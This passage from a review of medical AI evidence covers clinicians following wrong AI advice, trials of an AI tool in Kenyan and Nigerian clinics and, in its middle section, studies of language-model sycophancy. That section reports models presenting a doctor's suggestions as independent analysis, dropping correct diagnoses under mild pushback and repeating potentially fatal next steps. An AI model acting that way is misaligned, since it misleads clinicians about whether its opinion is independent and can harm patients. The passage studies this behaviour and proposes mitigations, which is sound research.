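The same thing could happen in a clinic. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who, according to the software, will not benefit, they will rarely see evidence that the software is wrong. But the effect may not depend on AI. The researchers had earlier run much the same task with members of the public, without describing the labels as AI-generated, and found the same pattern. That fits the argument of Zwaan and his co-authors about wrong information in general. The physicians also had only the label and the outcome to judge by, and nobody had told them whether the AI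 was validated or experimental. In practice, a doctor would have a medical history and test results, and might have colleagues who doubted the software.

### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

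| Experience of the radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Like Qazi's trial, the study compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the drops in accuracy overstate the harm compared with using no AI.

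Other experiments also suggest that AI misleads people with less relevant training more easily. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of radiologists. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. The researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people by Orson Xu's team, in which fluent explanations from an AI dermatology tool made laypeople more likely to trust it whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training but did not disappear.

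However, expertise doesn't guarantee that an individual doctor will reject wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues found that some radiologists with good overall accuracy followed every piece of wrong advice, while others rejected all of it. None of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible. A hospital that wanted to pick reliable checkers would probably have to test them.

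The evidence on explanations is mixed and depends on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step version clearly raised accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI.

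In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation (25% to 31%). This offers little support for the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians to spot and correct the model's errors. The benefit of seeing the reasoning seems to have come mostly from cases in which GPT-4 was right. Radiologists who saw the list gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of it 63% to 80% of the time. Comparisons between formats are rough, because GPT-4 did not make the same errors in every format.

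Citations can make an error more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage the AI cited supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one passage supported it. The cited passages were often about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them.

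Warnings worked better in a later trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

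That result may overstate how well the traffic light works. Three language models from different families supplied its ratings, and they had no particular reason to share the planted errors, because ChatGPT had not made those errors itself. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same errors, which makes a model's own errors harder for other models to catch. The light could well show green when the advice contains an error of that kind.

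Another way to warn clinicians is to withhold the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians stopped giving the extra unnecessary treatment, but they still missed 42% of the treatment that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Some apparently took a withheld pneumonia prediction to mean that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though every participant in that group had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, but a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

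It is still unclear whether training makes doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Qazi's first trial shows that trained doctors still follow it, but every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Experiments with planted errors can establish that the advice itself changed the doctors' decisions, because the researchers decide at random who sees an error. They also stay relevant longer than tests of a particular model, since a doctor's response to a plausible mistake does not depend on how often the latest model makes one. They are much less useful for estimating how many patients AI errors harm, partly because the researchers plant so many errors.

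| Experiment | Share of AI-assisted cases with wrong advice | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% (3 of 6) | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 24% (12 of 50) | Planted |
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% (2 of 8) | Planted |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% (4 of 18) | Planted |
| Lung pathology trial | 2.3% (120 of 5,264) | The AI's own |

The last row comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. Unusually, the wrong advice came from the AI's own errors rather than ones planted by researchers. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 cases. Most of these matches are not clear evidence of over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12,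 the pathologist had been right without AI but gave the AI's wrong diagnosis with it. Across the whole trial, 477 wrong diagnoses became right with AI.

Real AI errors often go uncorrected because the case is hard and the doctor does not know the answer either. Experiments with planted errors tend to miss this, since a researcher can put an error into a case that most doctors would get right. Such an experiment measures deference well but is a poor guide to errors that the doctor could not have caught anyway.

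Clinicians still deferred to the AI's errors when those errors were rare. Without AI, the pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those, or at least 31%. That is close to the 35% in Chanda's study, where the AI was wrong more often. Some of the switches may be due to chance, since a pathologist who looks at a difficult slide twice will not always reach the same conclusion.

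The other experiments had high error rates, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases their results. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation in the first three cases will probably be more suspicious of the next three. In a clinic he might go weeks without finding one, and people miss more targets when the targets are rare. This suggests that the experiments understate over-reliance.

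Because these experiments didn't involve real patients, they could overstate or understate how often doctors follow wrong AI advice in practice. Participants in Jabbour's study received a $50 gift card for about 20 minutes' work on nine cases, and no one would have suffered or sued if they chose badly. Doctors may take more care with a patient they know, and they can also examine the patient, order another test or call them. On the other hand, the doctors in Qazi's trial had no other patients waiting and more than 12 minutes for each case, which is more time than many doctors have for a patient's message.

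In practice, doctors also often ignore the AI. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. One reason may be that checking drafts is slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which found that correcting a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves. Unused drafts cannot mislead patients, but low use does not mean that the drafts doctors discard are the ones with errors.

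For these reasons, a miss rate from an experiment shouldn't be applied directly to a clinic. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and physicians miss two thirds of them, as they did in Biro's experiment. Then about 13 of every 1,000 drafts they send would still contain a serious error. That figure could approach 20 if physicians are less alert when errors are that rare, or be much lower if they take more care with real patients. Narrowing that range requires data from working clinics, such as those in a trial in Kenya.

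## Experiments on AI that adapts its answer to the clinician

In most of the experiments with planted errors, the researchers fixed the AI's advice before the doctor saw the case. But a doctor who types his own question into a chatbot influences the answer. If he writes "58-year-old with chest pain, probably reflux, what else should I consider?", the reply depends partly on the words "probably reflux". If he is wrong, the AI may repeat his mistake in what looks like an independent second opinion. In the earlier worked example, this raised the share of cases in which both were wrong from 2% to 11%.

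### How training on human approval produces sycophancy

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then usually train it further on human approval. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will give agreement a higher score, and the language model will agree more.

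Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In existing records of people's choices, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such a preference. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before this training, and agreement earns one point more than correction. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β = 1 and 65% of the time if β = 2. If correction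 earns more, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The prompts were factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. On roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

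Human preference may be a weaker cause than this suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. Information about the user had a larger effect. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. An assistant that stores a doctor's specialty and past opinions might therefore agree with the doctor more, although the profiles described invented people and not clinicians.

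### Open agreement and content steering

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied *content steering*, in which a model takes up a professional's suggestions in what it presents as its own independent analysis. For example, a doctor types in three possible diagnoses and asks for a fresh list. The AI returns five that include his three, and he can't tell whether it would have listed them without his input. This is harder to notice than sycophancy in a reply that begins "You're right, this looks like reflux", which a doctor can easily spot and discount.

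Researchers can test whether a doctor's opinion changed a model's answer by running the same case without the opinion. Lopez and colleagues measured steering as how much more the model's list of diagnoses overlapped with the doctor's when the model saw the doctor's opinion than when it worked alone. Steering in this sense can be useful, because it includes cases where the model picks up a correct diagnosis it had missed.

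Lopez and colleagues treat content steering as distinct from sycophancy, mainly because doctors can see when the model agrees with them but can't see steering. In practice the two overlap. A model that lists a diagnosis only because the doctor named it is sycophantic, whether or not its reply mentions the doctor.

### What a doctor's opinion did to the AI's diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of difficult cases. They tested eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much step-by-step reasoning the model did before it answered. Each setting received every case in three forms:

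- the case alone
- the case with expert input, which was a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, plus sensible next steps
- the case with misleading input, which was the same list without the right diagnosis, plus next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose and that could delay the diagnosis or harm the patient.

The researchers ran each form 20 times. Whenever they showed the model a doctor's opinion, they instructed it not to mimic the doctor and to analyse the case independently.

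Despite the instructions, expert input still steered the models' answers. The proportion of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% without any input to 93.5% with expert input. The proportion with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

In all 21 settings, expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from the model repeating the right diagnosis from the list it had just read. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot separate this repetition from any real improvement in reasoning.

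When given misleading input, the models included the right diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear pattern as reasoning increased.

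The misleading input left out the right diagnosis without arguing against it, and models then dropped a diagnosis they would otherwise have listed. A doctor most needs a second opinion when he has left out the right diagnosis, because he cannot rule out a disease he has not thought of. A doctor who insists on one wrong diagnosis might do more damage than the 5.4-point average.

The experiment has other limits. No doctor read the answers, so it meas

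s the AI's output and not the effect on patients. Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would probably have helped them keep to the right diagnosis. If so, the results understate the problem. To check realism, the researchers gave GPT-4o the opinions that real clinicians had written about six other cases. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

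### How often models repeated harmful suggestions

Clinicians rated the possible harm of each misleading next step on a World Health Organization scale. The table shows the share of these steps that models repeated in at least one of 20 answers, and the last column shows the share they repeated in more than half.

| Possible harm | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of all 21 settings | Average, in more than half of answers |
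|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.8% | 39.0% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 87.9% | 34.3% | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 90.2% | 31.1% | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 77.8% | 11.1% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most models repeated the most dangerous suggestions least often, but GPT-4o repeated more than three quarters of those that could kill the patient.

The first three columns overstate what a doctor would see, because a doctor normally asks once, not 20 times. They also include steps that the model would have proposed without the doctor's input. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps rose by at most half a percentage point when it was given that input, so the doctor probably had little to do with most of the steps the model "repeated". GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, which is clear evidence that the doctor's input steered its answers.

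The last column also shows the effect of a simple safeguard, in which a hospital could run each question 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average this removed 83.5% of the potentially fatal suggestions that had appeared at least once, and in 10 of the 21 settings it removed all of them. The improvement over a single answer would be smaller, because a doctor who asks once would see a step that appears in two of 20 answers only a tenth of the time. The filter also discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. It cannot remove an error that a model makes consistently, so GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

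Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the model that the doctor might be wrong. They tested three versions on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: an instruction that described the user as an inexperienced clinician, a sentence in the doctor's input beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", and both together. The doctor's statement of doubt worked most consistently. It restored the correct diagnoses that misleading input had removed, while still letting the models benefit from expert input.

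Averaged across the three models, these prompts reduced the share of severe suggestions that appeared in most answers from 7.7% to 0.5%. But the share of potentially fatal suggestions that appeared in at least one answer fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and one version of the prompt increased it with GPT-5.

A doctor who is confidently wrong will not say he is unsure. But software could add that statement to every question, because it did not reduce the benefit of expert input.

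### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Asking the AI before the doctor gives an opinion stops the doctor from influencing its answer, but that answer may then influence the doctor. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and doctor-first orders with 70 US physicians, almost all of them in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised for joint diagnosis.

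In one group, 27 physicians gave the AI the case and read its analysis before they answered. In the other, 43 physicians answered first using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its analysis with the physician's.

Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that used AI second, because the study had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's later improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again.

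The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The group that saw the AI first did score significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient.

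While running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that the AI seemed to be copying physicians who had answered first, despite instructions to analyse the case before considering their input. The team then examined 58 of the AI's analyses, half from each group, and compared them with the first answers of physicians in the group that used AI second. The AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

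The sample covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. Still, the difference is large, and it matches what Lopez and colleagues found with many more models.

Consulting an AI therefore carries a risk whether the doctor or the AI answers first. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning that he starts from it and adjusts too little. But if he gives his own answer first, the AI may anchor on that. Its list of possible diagnoses then looks like confirmation, and the doctor loses the chance to hear about a disease he had missed.

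The trial does not settle which risk is worse. Physicians who answered first still gained from an AI that had read their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The advantage of asking the AI first may only reflect how good the AI was at these cases. It scored 87% alone, compared with the physicians' 75%, so a physician who anchored on its answer would usually have gained. If the AI's answers had contained planted errors, as in Qazi's trial, anchoring would have lowered scores, and physicians who answered first might have done better than those who asked the AI first.

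### Models that give way over several turns

A doctor can also influence the AI by disagreeing with its answer. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 897 diagnostic cases. After each diagnosis, a simulated user objected four times. The objections began with mild confusion ("I am a bit confused"), moved on to repeated claims and personal anecdotes, and ended with open doubt about the AI's credibility.

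Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its original diagnosis through all four objections in 91.9% of cases, GPT-5 in 83.3%, GPT-4o in 38.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.1%. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes of diagnosis came after the first and mildest objection. All the models used polite phrases such as "You raise a valid point", but Gemini models tended to then defend their answer ("Yes, but…"), while Claude models tended to build on the objection ("Yes, and…").

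Kim and colleagues also asked the models 1,000 research questions with the answer yes, no or maybe. Most models were more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. The format may partly explain the difference, because some models tended to answer "maybe" and keep that answer, which is often wrong but hard to argue against.

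Rankings of models from such tests do not carry over to other tasks. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed AI doctors for treatment they did not need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in 46.7% of the time, the reverse of their order in the test by Kim and colleagues. *SycoEval-EM* required the models to refuse a treatment, whereas the test by Kim and colleagues required them to defend a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues also ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and with a limit on reply length. A hospital that wants to know how a model will respond to its doctors should test it on the questions those doctors ask.

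Newer models are less likely to adopt a user's mistaken diagnosis, but they still sometimes do. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models with simulated patients who believed they had a particular disease and said so three times without adding any new facts. When the patient's belief was wrong but close to the truth, the nine models made it their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. The rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the patient's belief when the disease was invented.

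These lower rates don't capture some of the instability. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close but wrong belief, mostly to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. So if a doctor objects to a correct diagnosis, the AI could drop it even without accepting the doctor's alternative.

Models also have trouble answering "none of these". Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, suggested diagnoses to models one at a time, as a doctor thinking aloud might. On cases from specialist medical journals, GPT-5.2 defended right answers almost as well as when it saw all the options at once (a drop of 2.3 points). When every suggestion was wrong, its success rate at rejecting them all fell by 29.5 points.

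Most of these simulated users were patients or had no stated profession, and a doctor may have more influence. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download. After a model had answered correctly, a user made a false claim. The models accepted it 5.1% of the time from a layperson and 9.0% of the time from someone who said they were a physician. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, saying so multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.62. Across all types of user, putting the verified answer in the models' instructions lowered the rate of giving in only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

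### When deference is reasonable

An AI is often right to change its answer when a doctor disagrees, because the doctor's opinion is evidence. Suppose an AI's own analysis gives a 60% chance of pneumonia, and a doctor who is right about such cases 80% of the time thinks the patient does not have it. If their judgements are independent, the odds of pneumonia fall from 1.5 to 0.375 (1.5 × 0.2 / 0.8), a probability of 27%, so the AI should change its answer. If the AI had started at 95%, the doctor's opinion would lower the probability only to 83%, and the AI should keep its answer with less confidence.

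The doctor goes wrong if he treats the revised answer as independent of his own opinion. In the first example, he begins 80% sure that there is no pneumonia. The AI takes his opinion into account and reports a 73% chance of no pneumonia. If he combines this with his own view as though it were new evidence, he will become 91% sure, when his confidence should have fallen to 73%. Amin and colleagues describe the same double-counting, except that here the doctor's own opinion is counted twice.

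Whether an AI should defer therefore depends on what the doctor is asking for. If he wants the best overall answer, the AI should give weight to his opinion and say so. If he wants a second opinion, the AI should ignore his opinion, even if that makes its answer less accurate.

New facts differ from opinions, and an AI should always take them into account. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever. A physician objected that the case did not say so, and the AI corrected itself, since the recorded temperature of 99.6°F was below the usual threshold. Anyone could check that objection against the case. Repeating an opinion adds no evidence, so a model that rejects an opinion the first time it hears it and accepts it the fourth time has probably responded to pressure.

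By this standard, a good model should switch much more often when the doctor is right than when the doctor is wrong. Kim and colleagues counted every change of answer as sycophancy, including changes from wrong to right, so most of their figures can't show whether a model does this. Lopez and colleagues measured the two cases separately. Their simulated doctor argued for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

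| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly every argument, so its agreement was almost useless to the doctor. GPT-5 with reasoning was the best of these four at telling correct arguments from incorrect ones, but it also rejected almost three quarters of the correct ones. Lopez and colleagues call such models "dogmatic". A stubborn model may still be the better choice for a doctor who wants a second opinion, because he can overrule it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its highest mark to a model that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid", and that explains its clinical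 reasons for disagreeing.

Models respond to the quality of an argument to some extent. In 20 of the 21 settings, they accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than a poor one. But they also respond to things that have little to do with evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a right diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one, and 73.9% of the time when the doctor only asserted it. GPT-5, run without reasoning, gave way more often when the doctor gave reasons. In the experiment by Ping and colleagues, models gave in to medical students almost as often as to physicians and considerably more often than to nurses, which is hard to justify by differences in expertise.

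### Keeping the two opinions separate

Lopez and colleagues suggest matching the order of consultation to the model. If the model readily changes its answer to agree with the doctor, the doctor should get its list of diagnoses before entering their own. This keeps the model's list independent but makes the doctor's less so. If the model rarely changes its answer, the doctor should treat that answer as a separate second opinion and not try to get the model to change it.

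A better arrangement would keep the doctor's and the AI's judgements independent. The doctor would record an answer where the AI cannot read it, the AI would analyse the case alone, and the software would show the two answers side by side only after both were complete. Everett and colleagues came close to this, but in the group where physicians answered first, the AI received their answers with the case and an instruction to set them aside at first. Having the software withhold the answers is more reliable, because models often fail to follow such an instruction. Berger and colleagues similarly propose separate judgements, with a second person to settle disagreements.

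Some risk would remain, because the AI can start to defer to the doctor once it compares the two opinions or discusses them with him. The doctor should therefore keep a copy of its first answer. The method also takes time. Physicians in the trial spent about 11 minutes on each case, and many would be reluctant to write out a diagnosis before every query.

Developers could also change the training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example where agreement earned one extra point, a one-point penalty would keep the model at its original 20%. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies that the belief is true. Hospitals that buy a finished model mostly have to rely on prompts and software design. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a test with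 600 conversations in which patients pressed for unsafe advice, prompting only partly reduced unsafe agreement.

A doctor's description of the patient may steer an AI even if the AI never sees his diagnosis. In these experiments, the AI received a complete case that someone else had written. In a clinic, the doctor often writes the summary himself, and if he suspects reflux, he may leave out that the pain spreads to the patient's left arm. An AI that reads the medical record directly would avoid some of this influence, but doctors write much of the record too.

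## Trials and observation of AI in working clinics

Much of the evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, see most of its patients without a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records software to check clinicians' work. When a clinician finishes entering a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before going on, and makes the final decision in both cases.

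Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

Here the clinician decides first and the AI then looks for mistakes, unlike in most of the experiments with planted errors. A clinician can therefore also do harm by dismissing a correct warning.

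### Fewer errors in the clinical notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received.

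A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common among clinicians with AI (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). The researchers estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

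Pairs of physicians who rated the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, employed several of its authors, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The physicians did not know about the AI tool, which gives some protection against bias in their ratings, but a company with a commercial interest in the result was still involved in most stages of the work.

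The result also depended on coaching. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Clinicians with AI left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then coached the clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without AI. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see little improvement.

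### No clear effect on recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested whether a decision support tool called AI Consult helps patients recover. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. The experts who judged these events did not know which patients' clinicians had the tool.

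Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other group. Neither result is clear evidence of an effect, and the researchers' estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

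The other results for patients, from both studies, are similarly inconclusive:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better at follow-up call (Korom and colleagues) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (Agweyu and colleagues) | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Hospitalisation or death (Agweyu and colleagues) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

However, the notes also improved in the trial. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and clinicians with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their recorded diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

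### How both results can hold

The two results are statistically compatible. If 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer treatment failures, the odds ratio would be about 0.87, well inside the trial's interval. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Under similar assumptions, detecting a 13% fall would take roughly 130,000 patients.

The effect on patients is probably smaller than that, because many errors in primary care do no visible harm. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated in the first study, yet about 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure. A clinician who prescribes an antibiotic for a child's viral cold makes an error, but the child usually recovers. Patients may even be happier with the wrong treatment. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received unsuitable medicines were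 less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%).

Another explanation is that AI improves the notes more than the care. AI Consult reads the notes and points out what is missing, and the experts judged care by the same notes. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down a question she had already asked, her rating goes up even though her patient's treatment hasn't changed.

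Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied the use of a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans. The researchers based their main comparison on 491 visits in which they had correctly randomised the order of the plans.

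The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw little or no improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

Academic doctors who had only the written records of 59 of these patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could be chance. The researchers had picked patients with unusually poor or much-changed ratings, so the 16-point difference does not apply to patients in general. The academic doctors may still have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure and they may have understood its long-term risks better.

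The health workers in Kano were also poor at telling good advice from bad. About 53% of the AI's recommendations would have brought their plans closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the recommendations they followed, which is only slightly better than picking at random. In one case the AI told a health worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug, although the patient's test was in fact positive.

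Poor notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions for laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

In the Kenyan trial, experts preferred what clinicians wrote with the AI tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in particular decisions, such as whether to prescribe antibiotics for a fever or start treatment for high blood pressure, although some of the groups compared were small. These results are a reason for caution about the University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

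### Correct warnings that clinicians did not follow

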